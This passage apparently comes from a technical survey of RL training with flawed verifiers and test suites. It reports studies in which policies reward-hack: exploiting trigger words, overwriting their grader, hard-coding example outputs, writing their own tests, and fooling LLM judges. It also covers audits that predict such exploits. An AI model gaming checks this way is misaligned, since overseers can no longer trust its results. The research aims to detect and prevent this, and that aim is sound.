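That changes if training penalizes moving away from the starting policy, as many runs do. Training then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and at that point the policy writes more wrong programs if J is lower.

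### Random errors in Python training

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the full test suites' verdicts as correct and randomly flipped some of them before computing the reward. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, or two passes through the problems. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the trained model solved on the first attempt. The untrained model solved 12.8%.

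| J | TPR | FPR | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

Runs with a higher J scored higher. With J = 0 the model barely changed, and with J = −0.1 it lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. Accuracy was still rising when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show that the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one.

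Of the two rows with J = 0.3, the one whose verifier had false positives ended 1.4 points worse. Rad and colleagues take this as support for the convergence rates in their theory, but those rates predict the opposite. In the theory, the remaining errors eventually shrink like 1/t² without false negatives and only like 1/t with them, where t is the number of steps.

The advantage gap at the start of training, J/σ, explains the result better. At a solve rate of 12.8%, it is 1.56 for the verifier with only false negatives and 0.68 for the one with only false positives. The false-negative verifier accepts so few programs that 73% of its groups of eight would contain no accepted program and give no signal. Accounting for group size reduces the ratio between the two gaps from 2.3 to about 1.25, which still agrees with the result. So even when errors are random, J alone doesn't determine the speed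 of learning, because σ depends on the mix of false positives and false negatives.

### The same error rates in four patterns

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied how random errors are grouped. They trained on 374 MBPP problems and evaluated on 90 others. The reward was the share of tests passed, except that a response without a properly marked code block got −0.25.

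They arranged the results for each group of rollouts in a grid, with a row for each program and a column for each test, and flipped 10% of the results in one of four ways. All four have the same error rates, with J = 0.8 for a single test result. The table gives the average noise-free reward at the final evaluation.

| What is flipped together | Qwen3 8B | Runs | GLM4 9B | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
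| Nothing (clean training) | 0.884 | 4 | 0.884 | 3 |
| The whole grid | 0.883 | 6 | 0.895 | 3 |
| One test's results for all programs | 0.881 | 2 | 0.869 | 1 |
| One program's results on all tests | 0.863 | 2 | 0.835 | 1 |
| Each result separately | 0.852 | 2 | 0.864 | 1 |

Flipping the whole grid does the least damage. This may be because every advantage in a group changes sign when every reward r becomes 1 − r, so with a flip probability of p, the average update is the clean one multiplied by 1 − 2p, which equals J. In nine groups out of ten, the comparison between programs is entirely right. Flipping programs one at a time instead leaves many groups with a few wrong rewards, and GRPO can magnify these errors when it divides by the standard deviation.

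Plesner and colleagues also analyze a case in which one random decision determines whether all the correct programs in a group are rejected, and a second, independent one determines whether all the wrong programs are accepted. If each error has a 10% chance, the correct programs still score higher in 81% of groups, the wrong programs score higher in 1%, and all programs get the same reward in the other 18%, which provide no training signal. The average update is again 0.8 times what it would be without errors, but its variance is half that of flipping whole groups. Identical error rates can therefore produce different training signals even when all the errors are random.

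Another experiment raised the noise rate for whole-group flips with Qwen3 8B. Averaged over two late evaluations, the reward was within 1 percentage point of clean training at every tested rate up to 20%. The reward was 1.4 points lower than clean training at 25% and 2.0 points lower at 30%, and the gap became substantial at 40%.

These figures are imprecise. The 95% interval for the difference at 20% noise runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, and at 5% noise from 4.3 points worse to 2.7 points better. The intervals account for variation between training runs but not for the choice of the 90 validation problems. On those problems, they still rule out a loss that is large relative to the reward gain from clean training, which was about 40 points (some of it from learning to format the answer).

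### What changes when the errors are fixed

The case for J relies on three assumptions. The chance of an error must depend only on whether a program is correct, so that every wrong program is equally likely to pass. The verifier's errors must be independent from one attempt to the next. For J to affect only the speed of learning, training must also last long enough for the slower runs to catch up.

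A test suite violates the first two because its verdict on a given program rarely changes. Plesner and colleagues note that their experiments do not model such persistent blind spots.

In Problem C, the wrong programs' average advantage of −0.10 combines +2.29 for the 12 that pass with −0.44 for the 84 that fail. If the errors were random, each wrong program would pass one time in eight, and over many visits all of them would become less likely. With a fixed suite, the same 12 receive +2.29 on every visit, the same as the correct programs. GRPO therefore suppresses the other 84 but does not favor the 4 correct programs over the 12 wrong ones that pass.

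J also changes as this happens. Suppose training cuts the rejected programs from 84% of rollouts to 20%, and the mix of correct and wrong programs among the accepted ones stays the same. The policy then writes 20% correct programs, 60% wrong ones that pass and 20% that fail. The FPR has risen from 12.5% to 75% and J has fallen from 0.875 to 0.25, with no change to the tests. Once the rejected programs are gone, the FPR is 100% and J is 0. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change over time. Their formula still gives the gap between the two averages at each moment, but the starting value of J does not predict the outcome of training.

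If the accepted programs keep their proportions to the end, the final solve rate equals the starting precision:

| Problem | J at the start | Solve rate at the start | Final solve rate, random errors | Final solve rate, fixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| B | 0.9 | 50% | 100% | 91% |
| C | 0.875 | 4% | 100% | 25% |
| D | 1 | 60% | 100% | 100% |

J ranks A as the worst of the four, but C ends up far below the others.

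Whether the proportions hold depends on the form of the update. Rad and colleagues group programs into modes, meaning recurring ways of solving a problem, and study how correct modes compete. If yᵢ is the share of mode i among the correct programs, it changes at a rate proportional to

yᵢ(yᵢ − Σyⱼ²)

Modes with a share above Σyⱼ² grow and the others shrink, so the most common mode at the start eventually takes over. This happens because the policy samples common modes more often, and so reinforces them more often. The shares stay constant under a different update rule, the natural gradient.

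Rad and colleagues state this for correct programs. The argument needs only that the competing modes have equal advantages, so it should also apply to all the programs that a fixed suite accepts. On C, the result then depends on how many different bugs the 12 accepted wrong programs contain:

- If all 12 are one mode and the 4 correct programs are another, the wrong mode starts with three times the share and wins. If the rejected programs also form a single mode, the solve rate rises from 4% to about 8% and then falls to zero.
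- If the 12 are split evenly between four modes, each has 3% of the rollouts and the correct mode has 4%. The correct mode wins, and the solve rate goes to 100%.

C has the same J, FPR and wrong share in both cases.

The calculation exaggerates the danger of a single bad suite because it assumes that the policy trains on each problem separately and without limit. In the Python experiment above, the policy trained on each problem only twice. It also used the same parameters for all the problems, so a bug that earns reward on one problem competes with whatever earns reward on the rest. A mistake is more likely to spread if it earns reward on many problems.

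### Planted triggers in arithmetic

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested errors that earn reward on every problem. They planted these errors in a checker for arithmetic questions such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which have answers that are easy to check exactly. One version of the checker also accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", another accepted any response containing "python", and a third accepted wrong answers close enough to the right one. For comparison, they used random errors.

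They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using four responses to each question. Every question appeared only once, so memorising answers could not help. The table gives the share of correct answers to 500 new questions.

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact (clean training) | 85.6% | 93.5% |
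| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random false positives at a rate of 50% lowered performance by 3 to 6 points. The "Certainly" trigger lowered it by 21 and 39 points, and the "python" trigger eliminated nearly all of the models' initial ability. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the main runs with three random seeds and in shorter runs with a 32-billion-parameter model.

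The two words have different effects because they lead the model to answer differently. A model trained with the "Certainly" trigger opens with that word and then does the arithmetic, mostly correctly. Its accuracy stops improving because almost every response soon earns the reward, so responses within a group rarely differ in reward. With the "python" trigger, the model writes code that it cannot run and then makes up the output. Training reinforces the whole response, so the model learns to answer in a way that leads to wrong results.

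Qwen plateaued partly because it solved questions less reliably. With the "Certainly" trigger, it solved 90.0% of the questions at least once in 16 attempts, almost as many as after clean training (91.0%). For OLMo, the share was 82.6% with the trigger, compared with 96.2% after clean training.

### Conditional advantage and starting frequency

To predict which triggers do harm, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t. They compute each response's advantage from the true verdicts instead of the faulty checker's, then average it over the responses that contain the trigger:

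C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) Σ A*(y), summed over the responses y in Sₜ

Here Sₜ is the set of responses containing t, and A* is the advantage under an exact checker. Suppose half the responses to a question are correct, so correct ones have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If three of the four responses containing a phrase are correct, the phrase's conditional advantage is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. A positive value means responses with the phrase tend to be better than average.

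The other quantity is the trigger's starting frequency, the share of responses that contain it before training. Egashira and colleagues measured both for three-word phrases in 10,240 responses and kept phrases with a frequency between 5% and 15%. They then trained OLMo with about 60 of these phrases as triggers, one phrase per run, for up to 300 steps. They describe four examples:

| Trigger | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the model learned |
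|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the instructions without answering |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | To use the phrase when describing an addition |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | To use the phrase in its first step |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To answer correctly without the phrase |

The two quantities together sort the outcomes:

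- **Frequent and negative: collapse.** The policy already produces the trigger often enough for GRPO to reinforce it, along with the bad answers that tend to accompany it.
- **Positive: plateau, whether frequent or rare.** The trigger spreads together with correct answers. Once nearly every response contains it, the checker accepts everything and learning stalls.
- **Rare and negative: little or no effect.** Correct answers earn reward without the trigger, and the trigger fades as they become more common.

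J, the true positive rate (TPR) minus the false positive rate, could not have predicted the differences in final accuracy among the four checkers. None of them rejects a correct answer, so their TPR is 100%. The untrained model gets about 80% of its answers wrong, so a trigger that appears in 12.8% of all responses can appear in at most 16% of the wrong ones. All four checkers therefore started with a J of at least 0.84, yet final accuracy ranged from 2% to 89%. The same model reached 87% when trained with a checker that made random errors and had a J of only 0.5.

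The sorting also has limits. "Rare" here means about 5% of responses, so the experiment provides little evidence about triggers that appear once in a thousand responses. Each phrase had only one run, and 18 of the runs stopped before 300 steps, partly because some collapsing models generated very long responses.

The result also depends on the policy. The checker with the "python" trigger had ruined two other models, but when the researchers used it to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model never wrote the word, the measured FPR stayed at zero, and training went normally.

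### Fewer errors with a worse result

In another comparison by Egashira and colleagues, reducing the number of errors made the result worse. They halved the range of the checker that accepts answers close to the right one, so that it accepted answers that were slightly too high but not slightly too low, or the reverse. Each one-sided checker accepts strictly fewer wrong answers at the start and so has a higher J, but both led to lower accuracy than the original, especially for OLMo. A likely reason is that errors on both sides pull the model in opposite directions, while errors on one side push it steadily towards overestimating or underestimating.

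J can also underestimate how well training will work, because a policy can learn to avoid false negatives that depend on the style of an answer. One checker rejected every response in English, including correct ones, so at the start its FNR was close to 100% and its J was close to zero. The models still learned the task, after a delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector.

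Even the FPR at the end of training predicts accuracy poorly. When Egashira and colleagues used an exact checker at one step in ten, the runs that had previously reached a plateau recovered most of the lost accuracy. The faulty checker's FPR still rose to 100% in most cases, because the models used the trigger while also answering correctly. With the "python" trigger, preventing collapse required an exact check at every second step.

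### Triggers that pay part of the time

The planted words earned reward every time, but Egashira and colleagues also tried triggers that earned it only with a certain probability. When "python" earned reward 80% of the time, learning was much slower, but the models no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. When the word earned reward 50% of the time, neither model exploited it, and training was close to normal.

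Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that can't be the whole explanation, because conditional advantage uses the true verdicts and so doesn't depend on how often the trigger is rewarded. A simpler possibility is that correct arithmetic becomes the better strategy. After clean training, the models answer 86% to 94% of questions correctly, so answering honestly eventually earns more reward than using a trigger that is rewarded 50% or 80% of the time, but less than using one that is always rewarded.

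This may be the most relevant result for test suites. Exploiting a gap in one problem's tests is rewarded every time, but only on that problem. Across a collection of problems, a bad habit such as ignoring large inputs is rewarded only where the tests miss it. If half the suites catch it, the habit resembles the trigger that is rewarded half the time, and a policy that can learn the correct method should tend to abandon it. However, a policy might learn to recognise the kinds of problems on which the habit works, whereas it cannot predict a random reward.

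### From planted triggers to gaps in tests

Nobody has measured conditional advantage for the gaps in a real test suite, but we can work out what it would be for a single bug. If every program with the bug is wrong, then on a problem with solve rate s,

C(bug) = (0 − s)/√(s(1 − s)) = −√(s/(1 − s))

This is −3 on problem A, −1 on B and −0.2 on C. A missed bug is far worse than the policy's usual output on an easy problem, but only slightly worse on a hard one, because nearly everything the policy writes there is wrong. Accepted bugs also make up 12% of rollouts on C, compared with 5% on A and B. C therefore resembles the trigger "reason step by", which led to collapse, although a bug confined to one problem has far fewer chances to spread.

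For wider habits, the calculation requires reference verdicts on both accepted and rejected programs. This means identifying what the false positives have in common, finding all the programs that share it, and checking how many of those are correct. Trying every possible solution, for example, might have a positive conditional advantage in a set of easy problems and a negative one in a set with strict time limits.

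Egashira and colleagues list the main limits of their study. They chose the errors by hand, used one kind of error at a time in most runs, and worked with arithmetic. They name code generation as one of the next things to test. Their trigger words have nothing to do with the answer, whereas a false positive in code usually comes from a program that attempts the task and gets something wrong.

There is less evidence from code. Plesner and colleagues replaced the MBPP tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached a best reward of 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then declined to 0.652, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs. The decline looks like a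 policy learning to exploit its judge, but the smaller judge also had lower precision and each judge was used in only one run, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of error from that of the error rate.

The clearest collapses in code involve a way to bypass the tests. Gupta and Joshi list two experiments, under the names Khalifa and Wu, in which the policy could overwrite the program that graded it. In Wu's, a small model eventually overwrote the grader in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. In Khalifa's, the policy found this exploit in only 4 of 14 runs. The exploit works on every problem, as do Egashira and colleagues' trigger words. By contrast, the ordinary false positives of a fixed test suite caused no measurable loss in Zhang's small models.

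### Reconciling the studies

Gupta and Joshi argue from their survey that most of the apparent conflict between such results disappears once we separate the kinds of error. The structure of the errors determines which outcomes are possible, and their rate mainly determines the cost within that range:

| Kind of error | Usual outcome | Effect of a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random, unrelated to what the program does | Slower learning | Longer delay, and lower accuracy if training stops early |
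| Systematic, and the policy can learn to trigger it | Plateau or collapse | The starting rate is a poor guide |
| Systematic, but tied to particular inputs and not something the policy can trigger | Gradual or limited loss | Larger loss |

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested random errors by reversing the rewards for a share of the questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.85% after clean training. With 50% reversed, where J is zero, it learned nothing. *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) tested errors tied to particular inputs by replacing the reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong references grew, and when all of them were wrong it was 9 points lower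 than with correct references.

The scheme is a useful summary, but it has exceptions even when errors are random. In the experiments by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4. *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025) reports losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random errors, depending heavily on the model. The training settings may explain part of that range, since restoring a standard limit on the size of each update recovered about 6 points in a short test.

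Most of the comparisons are also between studies that used different models, tasks and training methods. The distinction between random and systematic errors comes from Egashira and colleagues, whose experiments are the main ones that vary only the structure of the errors.

In practice, it is hard to decide in advance which row of the table applies. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough to reinforce it, which may become clear only during training. Test suites also fall between the two systematic rows. A gap is tied to one problem, but the policy can reproduce the bug repeatedly on that problem, and if many suites share the gap, the policy can be rewarded for the bug across the collection. An FPR of 10% could come from a hundred unrelated gaps or from one recurring bug that a tenth of the suites fail to catch. Telling these apart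 requires reading the accepted wrong programs and comparing them across problems.

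## Whether an audit before training shows where wrong programs will be rewarded

Predicting how mistaken rewards will affect a model is hard because it requires knowing which bugs the policy can repeat and on how many problems they will be rewarded. It may be easier to predict where those rewards will occur. Zhang's MBPP experiment, which supplied some earlier examples, is the most direct test of whether a small audit can do this.

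### One set of problems, two sets of tests

Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main questions and the thresholds for answering them before collecting the data. The models trained on 250 MBPP problems. Another 128 MBPP problems and the 164 HumanEval problems were used only for evaluation.

Each MBPP problem comes with about three original tests, and the extension MBPP+ adds about 105 more. Half of the training runs rewarded programs for passing the original tests, and the other half used only the extra tests. The two halves used the same problems, random seeds and settings. Three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each had five runs of each kind, and each run lasted 400 GRPO steps with groups of eight.

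The predictor is the leakiness score described earlier, here called the audited wrong share. It is a problem's wrong share among 16 programs sampled from the model before training, with the extra tests as the reference. The outcome is the problem's wrong share among the rollouts that earned reward from the original tests during training.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
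|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between audit and training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Problems compared | 216 | 200 | 164 |
| Rank correlation where the audited share was above zero | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Wrong share in training, flagged minus clean problems | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the problems ranked in exactly the same order in the audit as in training. Controlling for difficulty lowers the Qwen model's correlation only from 0.80 to 0.79, so difficulty explains little of the result.

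For the Qwen model, the audit flagged the 77 of 250 problems on which at least one sampled program passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded rollouts on those problems failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The rate over all 250 problems was 15%, which implies that the flagged problems accounted for about 90% of the apparent false positives.

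Zhang estimates that repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of the apparent false positives. This probably overstates what an audit before training could achieve, because the suites were ranked using counts from training. An auditor with only 16 samples per problem would pick some suites that aren't among the 18 worst. Some of the 18 also rank high because their extra tests reject correct programs, so those extra tests would need fixing.

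Repairing a test suite can introduce new errors. When Rajan had a language model write tests to close the gaps found in SWE-bench Verified, 65 of 105 new tests rejected the developers' fix. Running each new test on a known correct solution catches these errors, and Rajan repaired 9 of 11 suites using that check and repeated attempts.

### Groups in which every accepted program is wrong

The wrong share counts all rewarded programs equally, but a false positive does the most damage when no correct program in its group is accepted, because only wrong programs then receive positive advantage.

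Let c be the chance that a rollout is correct and accepted, and w the chance that it is wrong and accepted. A group of G independent rollouts contains no accepted correct program with probability (1 − c)^G. That includes the groups with no accepted program at all, which have probability (1 − c − w)^G. Subtracting them leaves

P(only wrong programs accepted) = (1 − c)^G − (1 − c − w)^G

In the running example with G = 8, this is 0.96⁸ − 0.84⁸, or 47%, for problem C and 0.2% for B. The 63% given earlier for C is the share among groups with at least one accepted program. Larger groups help because they are more likely to include a correct program. With G = 64, the figure for C falls from 47% to 7%, although wrong programs still make up three-quarters of those that earn reward.

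In Zhang's runs, among groups with at least one accepted program, the share in which all accepted programs were apparent false positives was 11.9% for the Qwen model, 13.7% for DeepSeek and 13.9% for Llama. Overall averages would not have predicted shares this high. About 50% of the Qwen model's rollouts passed both suites and 8.8% passed only the original tests. If every problem had those rates, the formula would give a share of only 0.3% for that model.

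The measured figure is about 40 times higher because the apparent false positives cluster on problems where almost no programs pass both suites. On problems with an audited wrong share of 100%, only 15% of the groups with both accepted and rejected programs included one that passed both suites, compared with 99% on problems with a wrong share of zero.

An audit can therefore calculate c and w for each problem and apply the formula to each, which gives a more useful estimate than an average. Any mistakes in the reference verdict will also affect this estimate. Less than half of the Qwen model's apparent false positives were truly wrong, and a faulty extra test that rejects every correct program creates exactly these groups, so the true figure is probably below 11.9%.

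### More reward, little measured harm

Of the Qwen model's rollouts, 58.8% earned reward with the original tests and 50.4% with the extra tests. The difference is the 8.37 points of extra training reward mentioned earlier, and nearly all of it comes from programs that pass only the original tests.

On the held-out evaluation problems, the model trained with the extra tests was 0.20 points better, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points worse to 0.74 points better. Zhang had decided in advance to call the harm small if its upper bound was below 1.5 points. The bound was 0.75 points, and five other ways of calculating it gave at most 1.07 points.

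A loss of 0.75 points would be small in absolute terms, but it would be more than a third of the gain from training. Both versions gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP evaluation problems and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval, or about 2 points overall. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that weak tests substantially reduce what a model can learn in a short run.

The audit also poorly predicted where any harm would appear. On the 47 evaluation problems with an audited wrong share above zero, the Qwen model did 1.60 points better after training with the extra tests, and five of those problems accounted for 60% of that gap. The DeepSeek model did 1.39 points worse with the extra tests.

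Zhang ran the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps, with three new runs of each version, because 400 steps might be too few for a policy to learn to exploit the tests. The share of groups with only apparent false positives did not grow detectably in any of the 12 runs. For DeepSeek, the statistical test could reliably detect a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. For Llama, it was much weaker and would have missed a rise of four points over the whole run about 63% of the time.

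Even 800 steps gave the policy few chances to exploit any single problem. The 2,821 apparent false positives in the Qwen model's five main runs are 8.82% of all rollouts, which implies about 6,400 rollouts per run. That is about 26 per problem, or about three groups of eight. The 800-step runs would have had about six groups per problem.

### The same measurement taken twice

The correlation of 0.80 shows only that each problem's wrong share persisted through a short training run. The predictor and the outcome are the same quantity, measured with the same two suites at two times, and the policy changed little between them.

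The correlation with the audit barely changed during training, from 0.77 early to 0.76 late. If the policy had learned to seek out gaps in the tests, the false positives would have spread to new problems or multiplied on a few, lowering the correlation. Training mostly rewarded mistakes that the models already made. Zhang sampled the original models on 11 problems with persistent errors, and on nine of them the typical wrong output was at least as common among the original models' apparent false positives as among the trained models'.

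Faulty extra tests also contribute to the correlation. If they reject every correct solution to a problem, both the audit and training will show a high wrong share, even if the original tests have no gap. Correcting the labels does not change the correlation, because it is calculated from the raw verdicts of the two suites. So the correlation doesn't show how well the audit predicts rewards for programs that are actually wrong.

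Much of the audit's predictive power may come from the problems and their tests rather than the model being trained. The audited wrong shares of any two of the three models had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.75, almost as high as the correlation between a model's own audit and its training. An audit of one small model might therefore be nearly as useful for another. However, the three models are similar in size, and a much stronger one would solve many of the problems that they fail.

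The experiment makes only one partial comparison of the metrics as predictors. Flagged problems are those that 16 attempts breached, and among them the audited wrong share still had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the share in training, so it adds information beyond breach status. Zhang does not test the FPR this way, or the TNR, which gives the same ranking in reverse.

If the policy stays the same, the wrong share is bound to predict exposure best, because it equals the exposure apart from sampling error, while the FPR leaves out how often the policy succeeds. Comparing the metrics becomes informative once training changes the solve rate a lot. In the earlier example where the policy learns to solve C half the time, the old wrong share of 75% would be a bad forecast, while combining the unchanged FPR with the new solve rate gives the correct 11%. No published study appears to have compared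 the FPR, breached-problem rate and wrong share as predictors for code tests.

### A contest between predictors in mathematics

In the closest study, *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, using another language model as the verifier. Such verifiers sometimes accept meaningless responses, like a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers wanted to predict which of 14 patterns like these the model being trained would exploit first.

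Before training, Lyu and colleagues measured the judge's FPR for each pattern and the pattern's propensity, meaning how often the starting policy produced it. The product of the two is the chance that a rollout contains the pattern and earns reward, which is w for one kind of error. They multiply this product by the number of rollouts per step and call the result exposure. Their exposure is a count, while this reference uses the word for a share of reward.

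Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern exploited first had the highest product of FPR and propensity in all 12, the highest FPR in six, and the highest propensity in two. For six further runs, the researchers chose two patterns that the product and one of its factors ranked in opposite orders, and recorded their prediction before training. The product's ranking was correct in all six.

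The FPR alone predicted whether a policy would exploit a pattern at all nearly as well as the product did. In random pairs of one exploited and one unexploited pattern, the product scored the exploited pattern higher 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the FPR and 85% for propensity.

An important limitation of these results is that only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy contained any of the patterns, and without intervention the policy exploited none. The researchers made the patterns more common by adding them to the fine-tuning data used before reinforcement learning. They replaced about a quarter of the examples in the main experiment, although the six later runs needed only 3% to 3.8%.

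The calculation is simpler for a test suite. On a given problem, the suite either catches a particular bug or misses it, so w for a missed bug is how often the policy writes that bug. It is still unclear how large w must be, and how long it must stay that large, before the policy adopts the bug.

In the main runs, a pattern became dominant after it had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. A bug confined to one of Zhang's problems could be rewarded at most about 26 times in a run, even if every rollout contained it. The settings differ too much for the same threshold to apply exactly, but the comparison suggests that Zhang's runs were too short to show whether a policy would learn such bugs.

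Problem difficulty also affected whether the policy exploited the judge. The researchers ran 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy for the policy. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and no pair showed the reverse. An accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones, as expected from the GRPO weights.

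The prediction also covers only the first exploit. In three of the four runs where the winning pattern had the lower FPR, a second pattern with a higher FPR later replaced it. While few responses earn reward, a common pattern can win even if the judge often rejects it. Once that pattern fills most of each group, another spreads only if the judge accepts it more often. An audit of the starting policy can therefore identify the first exploit but miss the one that dominates by the end.

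### What 16 samples miss

Suppose w is 1% on some problem. The chance that 16 samples include no accepted wrong program is 0.99¹⁶, or 85%, so the audit will usually miss the gap. The chance that 1,000 rollouts include at least one is over 99.99%. This is mainly why Zhang's audit missed the 74 problems on which training revealed apparent false positives.

Missing a gap in the tests often doesn't matter. If the policy solves the problem in about 500 of 1,000 rollouts and writes a wrong program that passes the tests in 10, about 2% of the accepted programs are wrong. The missed gap becomes serious if training reinforces the wrong program, and two situations make that more likely.

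If the policy never solves a problem, the 10 wrong programs are the only ones that earn reward, so the wrong share is 100%. Each will usually be the only rewarded program in its group and so get the largest possible advantage. The audit gives little warning, because usually none of its 16 samples passes and the audited wrong share is undefined. Such problems need more samples, or should be left out of training until the policy can solve them at least occasionally.

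Wrong programs can also earn reward through a shortcut that works on many problems. If 1% of a policy's programs use the same shortcut, the 16 samples for any one problem will probably miss it, but the audit's 4,000 samples should contain about 40 examples. Even a shortcut used in one program per thousand has a 98% chance of appearing in the audit. To find it, the auditor has to group the wrong programs by what they do, because a table of wrong shares by problem would show the 40 examples as isolated mistakes.

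More samples would still leave the course of training uncertain. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 GRPO runs on LeetCode programming problems. In most of them, the policy could earn reward by writing its own test function, which the grader then ran. The researchers sampled 1,024 programs per problem before training, enough to measure even rare behaviour well. A higher starting rate of this exploit did not always lead to an earlier takeover, defined as the first step at which half of the rollouts used it.

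Part of the reason is that the takeover also depends on the training settings. Starting from the same model, Deng and colleagues varied the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem. These changes shifted the takeover substantially, and more rollouts could make it happen earlier. An audit of the starting model would give the same result for every run, so it could not predict the differences between them.

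To predict when the exploit would take over, the researchers fitted a simulator to 10 complete runs of a smaller model. It tracks how often the policy writes correct and exploiting programs for each problem, and how rewards on one problem affect the others. For eight new combinations of settings with a larger model, it predicted the median takeover step with an average error of 11%, compared with 24% when using five real runs of each combination as the forecast. The simulator is promising, but the researchers tested it only on the test-function exploit, and fitting it requires some training runs in which the exploit has already taken over.

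### Combining sampling with a deliberate attack

An adversarial search can find gaps that the policy rarely reaches. In the first version of Rajan's audit, single attempts breached 9 of 49 tasks. Two further rounds, in which the attacking model saw the logs of its failed attempts, breached five more. Finding the same gaps by sampling an ordinary policy could take thousands of programs.

Since an attack doesn't show how often the policy would write such programs, the two methods work best together:

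1. Have a strong model attack each suite, and confirm that each passing program is wrong.
2. Describe the mistake in each one, and group mistakes that recur across problems.
3. Search the policy's own samples for the same mistakes, and use their frequency as an estimate of w.
4. Repair first the gaps that the policy already reaches, then those that would reward the same mistake on many problems.

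Lyu and colleagues did much the same with a known list of patterns. For code, step 3 is harder because the same bug can take many forms. On the MBPP problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 truly wrong programs that Zhang examined were different, so searching for matching text would have missed nearly all of them. Comparing outputs on the inputs that expose the bug works better.

If none of 4,000 samples contains the mistake, the rule of three puts its frequency below about 0.08%. That is reassuring for the start of training, but a run with 256 rollouts per step could still produce the mistake about once every five steps.

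### Measuring again as the policy changes

Repeating the audit during training takes little extra sampling because the policy already generates programs. An auditor can save the rollouts from a few steps, run the stricter suite on the programs that were rewarded, and compare the results with those of the first audit. Plesner and colleagues did this continuously for their language-model judges, running the real tests alongside to calculate each judge's accuracy, precision and TPR on the policy's latest programs.

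Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a verifier's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. This makes studies easier to compare, but someone who wants to stop a bad run needs measurements before the end. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the FPR of the checker that accepted nearly correct answers rose to almost 100% by about step 50, so a first check at step 100 would have come too late.

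The few measurements of drift for code give mixed results. In Zhang's runs with the Qwen model, the wrong share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within the noise. The share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek.

Deng and colleagues found a very different pattern in a smaller set of 20 runs, where a program earned full reward if it passed either the complete tests or just the examples printed in the problem statement. At first, most of the programs that passed only the examples were ordinary failed attempts, and few hard-coded the expected answers. Yet the hard-coded programs eventually dominated training. One of them, for a problem about colouring a grid, returned the right answer for the three grids in the examples and 0 for any other grid.

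Hard-coding probably came to dominate because it works on any problem with visible examples, whereas an ordinary bug helps on only one. An audit that reported only the overall share of wrong programs would mostly have reflected mistakes that did not become dominant. The prompt also made hard-coding unusually easy by showing the examples and asking for the most minimalist code that would pass them.

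The contrast suggests tracking each kind of mistake as well as the total. Tracking w alongside the wrong share also helps, because the share falls when the policy writes more correct programs, even if it writes as many accepted wrong ones as before. For example, if c rises from 40% to 50% while w stays at 6%, the wrong share drops from 13.0% to 10.7%. Zhang attributes a fall in the Llama model's truly wrong share in the 800-step runs to this kind of dilution.

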